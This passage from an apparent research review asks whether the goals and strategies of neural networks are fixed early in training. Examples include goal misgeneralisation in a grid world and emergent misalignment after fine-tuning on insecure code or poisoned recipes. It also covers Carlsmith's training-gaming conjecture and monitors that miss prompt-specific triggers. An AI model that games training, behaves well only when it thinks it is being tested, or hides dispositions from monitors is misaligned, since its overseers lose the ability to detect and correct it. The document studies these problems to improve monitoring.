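Image classifiers look more like the saddle case. Kwok and colleagues removed all randomness from training, so two copies of a network would stay identical unless one was disturbed. They then changed one copy once and let both finish training. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start produced a large error barrier between the finished copies. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only disturbances about a tenth as large as the initial weights left any barrier.

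Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, with changes of about one part in ten million. In VGG-16, a change before roughly step 2,500 led to a large barrier between the two copies later in training, and the copies disagreed about many test images. Later changes had little effect. Zhou and colleagues found the same step by looking for the point where the weights change direction, but this requires checkpoints from before and after that point, so it could not have been used to predict the step in advance.

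The simple saddle model does not fully explain how copies diverge. Near a single saddle, the distance between two copies should grow exponentially, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier did. They also found that stability does not always increase with training. On two language tasks, BERT models with 2 million steps of pretraining were more sensitive to disturbances during fine-tuning than models with 20,000 or 200,000 steps, which suggests that a new stage of training can reopen a choice.

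A barrier can separate two networks that use the same strategy, so these experiments show only that the region of weight space where a run ends is often settled early.

### Features that sort themselves early

Yang tracked individual features of a sparse autoencoder instead of whole networks. The 2,048-feature autoencoder was trained for 20,000 steps on the hidden states of a frozen language model. For each feature, Yang took the 100 tokens that activated it most and measured its purity, the share of those tokens that belonged to the most common part of speech among them. A feature that responds only to verbs has a purity of 1, while 100 random tokens have a purity of about 0.22.

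| Training step | Correlation between purity at this step and final purity |
|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.06 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 464 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

Yang dates the start of the split to step 261, and before then a feature's purity was almost useless for predicting how it would end up. At step 1,000, 5 per cent of the way through training, purity was already a useful predictor. The tenth of features with the highest purity at that step finished with an average purity of 0.82, and the lowest tenth finished with 0.47. The average over all active features was 0.58 in one of the three runs, so early purity identified future winners better than future losers.

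A correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the final ranking unexplained, and much of the sorting took place between steps 2,154 and 10,000. Purity also doesn't measure which part of speech a feature responds to, so a feature could switch from nouns to verbs and keep the same score. The early ranking therefore partly predicts how cleanly a feature will respond, but it is not evidence that the feature has committed to a meaning. Yang also did not disturb the features to test whether an early push could change how they turned out.

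### Two rules of grammar

Competing strategies are clearer in language models. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues found that training noise alone can send fine-tuned language models to different basins. Kwok and colleagues contrast this with the more stable behaviour of image models. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied a case with two strategies that are simple to state.

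In one experiment, small transformers were trained to turn statements into questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and another moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a correct question. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every model learned the training questions perfectly, but those questions all fit both rules, so only the held-out questions showed which rule a model had learned.

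The deciding factor was a side task in which the model copied statements. Some of these were centre-embedded, meaning that a clause such as "who doesn't sing" comes between the main subject and its verb. If the training data had no such statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. If all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most models strongly favoured it. With a mixture, the result varied by seed. Runs whose accuracy on held-out questions stayed steady during training all finished at either 0 or 100 per cent.

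In the biased pitchfork model, the copied statements act as the bias h, since they change the odds without making either rule wrong on the questions. Other runs fit this model less well. Their accuracy on held-out questions swung up and down for much of training, while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. A weight that has settled behind a growing barrier should not produce such swings. Qin and colleagues found them mainly when the data mixed both kinds of statement or had only moderately varied sentence structures. A fork test at one checkpoint of such a run would reveal little about which rule the network follows later.

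### Later evidence from more seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for the same two-way division in other tasks. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that did poorly. Below a minimum size, there was no successful group. Above it, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

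They found a similar division in larger models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, to random weights, then trained it further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 random restarts per mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most models scored close to zero because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero while another scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored roughly 25 per cent or higher. A model three times as large did so in every run with only 10 per cent questions.

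The runs also split into two groups by loss at 10 per cent, so the division is not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. However, failing to use the answer format is more like lacking a skill than using a rival strategy. The experiment shows that a change in data can gradually shift the odds of an all-or-nothing result. The selection formula predicts more specifically that the share of successful runs should follow the S-shaped curve of Φ if each addition of data increases the bias by the same amount, but three mixtures are too few to test this.

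### Steering without new data

Gibson and colleagues moved the threshold between two strategies without changing the data or the loss, by slowing the learning of one attention pattern. Li and colleagues (2025) found that regularisation, architecture and the random seed all influenced which of two rules a transformer learned for judging brackets. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) builds on those experiments. Weight decay, a form of regularisation, is an imprecise way to control the outcome because it also changes how long generalisation takes.

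A more direct method is to bias the network's attention. Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores at the positions that mattered, following a method by Gopalani and Hu. In a task where each cell of a 512-cell row depended on its neighbours in the previous row, ordinary training made no progress, but networks with a large enough bonus learned almost immediately, without a plateau. However, the researchers had to know in advance which positions mattered, and the experiment showed only that the bonus speeds up learning of one solution, not that it can decide between two.

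A more gradual curriculum corresponds to a slower ramp. *Principled Curriculum Learning* reported better generalisation from following a solution in small steps, but did not count how often each of several strategies won. Because the selection formula depends on only the fourth root of the ramp speed, slowing the curriculum would probably help less than a modest change in the bias, unless the slowdown is very large.

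### Patterning

Patterning calculates which changes in the training data would push a network towards a chosen internal structure. Wang and Murfet start from a trained network and sample many weight settings close to its own. For each training example x, they then compute a susceptibility,

χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − L),

where φ is the property they want to change, ℓ_x is the loss on the example, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance across the sampled settings. If φ tends to be high where the loss on x is low, giving x more weight in training should raise φ.

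With several properties, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ, and a small change Δd in the weights of the examples changes the properties by

Δφ = χ·Δd.

Patterning solves this equation in reverse. Given a desired Δφ, the best change to the data is Δd = χ⁺·Δφ. Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, a substitute for the inverse that gives the smallest change in the data. The calculation is exact only for very small changes.

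The first test used a language model with 3 million parameters. The researchers used susceptibilities to identify tokens linked to the induction circuit, then multiplied the loss on the most strongly linked tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout training. Across four models at each setting, a multiplier of 0 consistently prevented induction heads almost entirely, while multipliers of 2 and 4 made them form earlier. Models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads, while ordinary models usually had one. Removing these tokens from the loss also affected how the model responded to numbers and parts of words.

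In the second test, a transformer had to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", so the network could succeed in training either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a network that counts accepts them.

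Both rules have zero loss on the training data, so the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used 30 finished models to measure how each training string affected the LLC of both solutions. Under simplifying assumptions, the best weight for a string is proportional to the difference between its effects on the two LLCs (its susceptibilities). If extra weight on a string would raise counting's LLC by 3 and nesting's by 1, adding more strings like it should favour nesting.

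They generated two kinds of extra strings on this basis and trained 100 new models on each dataset. With the original data, average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.310, because most models counted and some checked the nesting. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two surplus closing brackets reduced accuracy to 0.004, and every model counted. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised it to 0.497. Both rules classify all of the added strings correctly, so the new data changed the outcome without ruling out either strategy.

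The increase to 0.497 is less convincing than the fall to 0.004. The 100 models came from only ten seeds, each combined with ten data orders. The strings were also meant to raise the LLC of counting, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions and lowered nesting's more, so the push went in the intended direction for a reason the calculation had not predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data may have been too large for a linear approximation.

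The LLC also does not predict the odds of each solution winning. For an idealised Bayesian learner, lowering a solution's LLC by 1 multiplies its odds by n, the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples, even a small difference in LLC would make nearly every model learn the same rule, yet on two of the three datasets, different models learned different rules. The formula for a biased pitchfork allows such a mixture, but nobody has measured its three quantities in this task.

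### Comparison with simpler changes

Wang and Murfet compared patterning only with unmodified data, so there is no evidence yet that it works better than a simple change chosen by hand. In the induction experiment, leaving out repeated passages can produce the same suppression, as Howe's blocked runs prevented induction heads this way. In the grammar experiments, Qin and colleagues strongly favoured one rule by choosing sentences using linguistic theory, without computing any susceptibilities. In the bracket task, the obvious simple change would be to include some of the omitted strings with the correct label, which would penalise counting directly.

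Patterning could still be useful when nobody has examples that separate the strategies, or knows which feature of the data favours each one. In the bracket task, however, it required finished models that had already learned each rule, which a developer with a single run would not have. A fair comparison would train separate sets of models with the same number of added strings, chosen at random, by hand or by susceptibility, and count how many models in each set learn each rule.

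None of these interventions was timed using a predicted crossing. The data changes were in place from the first training step, and Wang and Murfet leave adjustments during training to future work. Their results show that a push can change which strategy wins, but not that there is a best moment to apply it.

A direct test would apply the same temporary change in data at different points in training, including one chosen in advance from a forecast, and count how many runs end with each strategy. Every group of runs should receive the same total amount of extra data, so that only the timing differs. The bracket task is small enough for this test, which needs about 90 independent runs for each point in time to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of runs that learn a given rule.

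## Can the formation of goals and dispositions be monitored this way?

In the bracket task, both rules gave the right answer on every training string, so only the strings omitted from training showed which one a network had learned. Goals pose the same problem, because two goals can earn the same reward throughout training and lead to different behaviour only in situations that training never included.

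### How a goal differs from a capability

A capability is something a model can do, and a test for it has right and wrong answers. Howe could detect induction heads by checking whether a network copied repeated text, because copying lowered the loss on the training text. A goal is what a model uses its capabilities for. Suppose a delivery robot has only worked in one building, where everyone who receives parcels works on the third floor. It might have learned to take parcels to the person named on the label, or to take them to the third floor. It navigates equally well in both cases, and its delivery record is the same until a recipient moves to another floor.

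Goal-like structure is internal organisation that makes a model pursue the same outcome across varied situations. Researchers can test for it by changing the situation so that the same outcome requires different actions. For example, if a robot usually takes the stairs to the third floor but takes the lift when the stairs are locked, that is better evidence of a goal than repeating a memorised route. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering the user, and need not serve any particular outcome.

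### Carlsmith's conjecture

Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, part of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), discusses the idea that a model's goals might become fixed during training. This "crystallization hypothesis" applies only to a model that already has long-term goals of its own and seeks high reward in training because that will help it pursue those goals later, which Carlsmith calls training-gaming. According to the hypothesis, the model's goals then stop changing because they already lead it to seek as much reward as it can get, so further training can improve only its skill.

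Carlsmith doubts the strict version because it assumes that goals and skills are separate parts of a model. In his example, an altruist stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for good causes, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reward good stacking, and the altruist might well come to love bricks.

Another objection, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, matters more for forecasting. A model with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of making staples would have the same reason to seek reward in training, so training could turn one into the other without any change in reward. Such a model would have committed to training-gaming but not to a particular goal, and a change of goal would not show up in the loss curve. Larsson's drift between equally good solutions is a mathematical example of change that the loss does not register.

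All of this is conjecture. *A post mortem for my goal crystallisation project* describes an attempt to test it, which gave no usable result because the fine-tuned model only imitated the reasoning in its training examples.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Elliott and colleagues studied a much simpler system, in which a network's apparent goal changes in stages. The network steers a mouse through an empty grid of 11 by 11 cells. It sees the whole grid and moves the mouse up, down, left or right. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out. Reaching the cheese after T steps earns a reward of

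γ^(T−1),

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so faster routes earn more. In a share α of the episodes, the cheese starts in a random cell. In the rest it is in the top-left corner. The grid is a simplified version of one from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which traces the idea to a proposal by Hubinger in 2019.

The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the expected reward exactly and check the network's preferred move in each one. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, training typically went through three phases after a brief period of random movement. The LLC figures come from 25 runs.

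| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift to the corner | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner by way of the cheese | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Drifting wastes moves because, once the mouse is in the top row, half its moves push against the wall. The second phase removes this waste, but the mouse still misses most cheese that is not in the corner. Cheese in a random cell lies on a shortest path to the corner only about 29 per cent of the time.

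Each change of phase brought a sharp fall in regret, the gap between the network's expected reward and the best possible. The LLC rose at the same time, as expected from the free-energy formula. The LLC is therefore useful for telling the phases apart, but it gave no advance warning of the changes. Estimating it also takes a lot of compute, with each estimate using about 144 million simulated episodes. The LLC can also change when behaviour does not. During the last phase, it gradually fell while the mouse kept taking the same kind of route.

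The mouse in the second phase may not have the goal of reaching the corner. In an empty grid, "get to the top-left corner" and "go up and left until the walls stop you" produce the same moves. They would produce different moves if a barrier meant that reaching the corner required going down or right first. Elliott and colleagues classified the phases by behaviour alone, so their results show a change of strategy but not whether any goal-like structure formed.

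### Settings that delay or remove a phase

The researchers also trained 14 or 15 networks at each of twelve combinations of α and γ. Drifting began early at every setting. The number of training steps before the mouse moved on to the corner phase was approximately

−180 + 688·α + 15.1/(1 − γ).

For α = 0.5, this gives about 670 steps at γ = 0.97, 920 at 0.98 and 1,670 at 0.99. The discount factor γ matters because it determines how much wasted moves reduce the reward. Ten extra moves reduce it by 26 per cent at γ = 0.97 but by only 10 per cent at 0.99. Raising α by 0.1 adds about 69 steps, probably because the mouse then gains less from reaching the corner efficiently.

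The formula's largest error was only 9.1 per cent, but the researchers measured it on the same runs they used to fit the formula. The formula also cannot predict whether the corner phase will occur. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, the networks went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese, yet the formula still gives a time for the corner phase. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped the corner phase. If the cheese is always in a random cell, the corner has no special value and the network goes through neither of the first two phases.

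### When two goals always earn the same reward

If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, seeking the corner and seeking the cheese earn the same reward. The 2025 study that introduced the grid found that a network trained this way heads for the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else.

The free-energy formula, with the gap in regret in place of the gap in loss, shows why more training does not help. The corner strategy loses reward only in episodes with randomly placed cheese, so the regret gap is proportional to α. If the LLC gap stays the same, reducing α from 0.6 to 0.006 multiplies the critical value of n/log n by 100, where n is now the number of episodes. At α = 0 the regret gap is zero, and no amount of data makes the learner switch. Gradient descent is not expected to produce a switch either, however long training lasts, because both goals earn the same reward.

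This is the most important case for monitoring goals, because there is no event to detect. A transition detector that raised no alarm would be working correctly, yet the mouse would still go to the wrong place once someone moved the cheese. A test with the cheese moved would reveal the problem immediately, but someone has to think of running it. Including such episodes in training creates a difference in reward between the strategies and can eventually change which one the mouse uses. Elliott and colleagues suggest that patterning could help choose such changes to the training environment.

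They also argue that larger systems could learn simple but unintended strategies instead of the intended ones. For instance, a policy of acquiring resources might be simpler than one with a separate approach to each of many tasks. They extrapolate this from the formula, which they have tested only in the grid.

### A broad change from narrow training

Language models provide a less artificial case. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. This effect is called emergent misalignment. A model that misbehaves only when writing code and one that misbehaves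 everywhere would both fit the training data, so the narrow and broad responses are rival strategies, like the corner and the cheese.

Turner and colleagues, also in 2025, looked for when the broad response forms. They trained a rank-1 adapter, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and adds a correction built from two vectors, so any new behaviour has to come from a few numbers that are easy to follow. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the direction responsible for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps, across several model families and sizes. The transition appeared both in the adapter's weights and in how misalignment changed when they scaled those weights.

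Arnold and Lörch (2025) borrowed the order parameter from physics, where it is a number that distinguishes two phases of a material. Their order parameters are properties of a model's answers, described in plain English and scored by another language model. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* reports that they found the model's behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient peaked. If the peak reliably came before such changes, it would give useful advance warning of them.

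What such monitoring detects depends heavily on the choice of order parameter. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the behavioural change that Arnold and Lörch measured, and was the last thing to get worse. Most of the change was in style and persona, so a measure of overall change in the answers would mostly have tracked those. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates misalignment into eight behaviours and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ considerably in which behaviours have changed. A misalignment rate therefore can't show by itself that a model is pursuing one outcome across situations.

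A sharp transition in this set-up also need not be a crossing, because a rank-1 adapter multiplies two trained vectors, and such products can jump even when the settings are fixed. The timing depends on the training method. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models with somewhat larger adapters, the internal drift built up over about 60 steps, but when they trained all the weights, it levelled off within 10 steps.

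In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a model towards the narrow strategy by changing how the learning rate varied during fine-tuning. No schedule, out of 29 according to an earlier version of the paper, produced a model that had learned the task equally well and was better aligned. They tested one model and one kind of data, so a narrow solution may still be reachable in other ways. They also found that a model's hidden states before fine-tuning helped to predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards, so part of the outcome was predictable before the run began.

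### Misalignment before or after the task

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how often insecure code has this effect and when it appears. They fine-tuned twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, using two seeds for each. Since any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

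Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three others were misaligned with one seed. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment, but its alignment then fell sharply. Across the seven affected runs, the models had also learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment.

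By contrast, all twelve models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, starting on average at only about 39 per cent progress. Stopping training early enough to prevent this would also have kept the models from learning much of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the result to overlap between the training data and the test, since bad medical advice itself harms people.

These dates mark when a difference became statistically significant, and it may have begun earlier. In one run a gap of 0.99 points was not significant, while in another a gap of 1.00 was. The order of events also varied between seeds. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became less truthful after learning 6 per cent of the coding task, and the other did so only after learning all of it. Two runs of Llama-3.1-70B differed in the same way. A lead time measured in one run could therefore be badly wrong for another,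 even with the same model and data.

*Emergent Misalignment* proposes using invented facts in a model's answers as an early sign of malicious answers, which requires no access to the model's internals. Its experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model, at every fine-tuning checkpoint. With medical data, invented facts became common 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers appeared. With mathematical data, invented facts also increased, but malicious answers never followed, so an alarm based on invented facts would have been false. Howe's simple rule has a similar problem when the previous-token head forms for another reason.

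### An attempt to reproduce the transition

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce both the misbehaviour and its internal signs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They also tried the reverse order. One version used a rank-1 adapter, as Turner and colleagues had, and another used a larger adapter. At intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

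The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned. Just 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse the change, and the model stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. This apparent commitment to good behaviour depended largely on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid and lasting recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

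The internal signs were also unreliable. One, taken from Turner and colleagues, was how sharply the adapter's path through weight space turned, measured by comparing its position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. This measure peaked near step 200 in the first round of training, but the peak did not coincide with a change in misalignment. In later rounds it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradient had only one clear peak, also near step 200, which the researchers considered spurious.

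These results are a good reason not to rely on either signal as an alarm, but they are weaker evidence that the transition Turner and colleagues reported was an artefact. Rao and colleagues used a single model and mainly one dataset. They also compared the peak in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from the larger adapter, and the two need not change at the same time. The problem with answer length affected the recovery, but they did reproduce the initial misalignment.

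Nghiem and colleagues found broad misalignment in four models with three seeds each, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code caused it in only a minority of models. The evidence suggests that narrow training can change behaviour broadly, and that the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. Researchers still dispute whether a sharp, repeatable internal event marks the onset of this change. To settle this, someone would need to repeat the rank-1 experiment in several models with many seeds, test behaviour at closely spaced checkpoints, and include harmless training answers of the same length.

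Even a repeatable event would not establish when a model commits. That would take fork tests at checkpoints around the event.

### What a monitor of goals would need

Howe's forecasts of induction heads relied on a known precursor, runs in which the heads could not form, and repeated seeds. Monitoring goals also requires situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour.

| Requirement | Mouse and cheese | Fine-tuned language models | Full training of a large model |
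|---|---|---|---|
| Situations that separate the goals | Cheese away from the corner | Questions unrelated to the training task | Only for goals that someone has thought of |
| A known precursor | None so far | Several candidates, none reliable | None for goals |
| Runs in which the goal cannot form | Cheese always in a random cell, which rules out the corner goal | Approximated by matched harmless data | Normally none |
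| Repeated seeds | 14 to 25 at each setting | Usually two or three | Usually one run |

In one of the best-controlled comparisons, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of four models for each of three seeds, one on dangerous advice about extreme sports and the other on safe answers to the same prompts. After training, 7 to 26 per cent of answers were misaligned in the first group, and less than 0.5 per cent in the second. But the safe training also moved the hidden states a long way. In two of the models, they moved 72 and 65 per cent as far as under the dangerous training.

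A monitor based on distance alone would therefore risk many false alarms. The researchers' monitor also uses the direction of movement, measured along seven axes such as honesty and power-seeking. They found each axis before fine-tuning by comparing the model's hidden states under instructions that encouraged the trait with those under instructions that discouraged it. In the extreme-sports runs, this monitor flagged 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous ones.

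The monitor had to learn from earlier runs what dangerous movement looks like. When the researchers removed all the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from its examples, it missed 68 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model that was not among its examples, the main version missed every dangerous checkpoint, while a simpler version missed about a third. Calibrating the main version on runs of the larger model reduced its misses to 16 per cent, but a developer training a new large model would have no earlier misaligned runs of that model to learn from. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began.

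Some of the requirements can be met at a large scale, because fine-tuning needs far less compute than full training. Schreiber and Goldstein had both secure-code controls and repeated seeds for a model with 671 billion weights. However, they used only two seeds. If both runs become misaligned, the true share of runs that do so could still be as low as 22 per cent.

Situations that separate goals are hardest to find in the case Carlsmith describes. A training-gaming model would behave well whenever it believed it was in training, and might do the same in a test it recognised, so the tests would have to be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The mouse cannot recognise tests, so the grid experiment cannot show how well a monitor would work on a model that can.

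### Goals that the tests never touch

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a standard test can easily miss a disposition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20 per cent of the set, all contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers usually use to measure emergent misalignment. But when one of those questions mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When the model was asked how to make money quickly "in the maritime industry", 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

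More samples of the same questions would not have helped. Finding no cases in 100 answers to each of eight questions suggests that the true rate on those questions is below about 0.4 per cent, but the rate on questions about fishing could still be higher.

The gap was larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the coding examples, the rate was 25 per cent. In another experiment, they trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The resulting models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of code. A researcher who monitored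 such a run with only the standard questions would see misalignment disappear and might conclude that the model had changed strategy, when the misbehaviour had only become limited to certain prompts.

Measurements of hidden states can have the same limitation. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor averages the hidden states over 115 neutral prompts, so the average might hardly change if fine-tuning altered a model's response only to prompts about fish. They say their results offer no guarantee against deliberately hidden triggers. Hennick and Corlouer's probe set shares this limitation.

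In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the triggers resembled the harmful training data. A developer who knows which data are suspect can therefore write test prompts that match their style and subjects. Such prompts do not help with harmful examples that nobody has noticed, or with a goal like the mouse's, which formed even though every training episode was correct.
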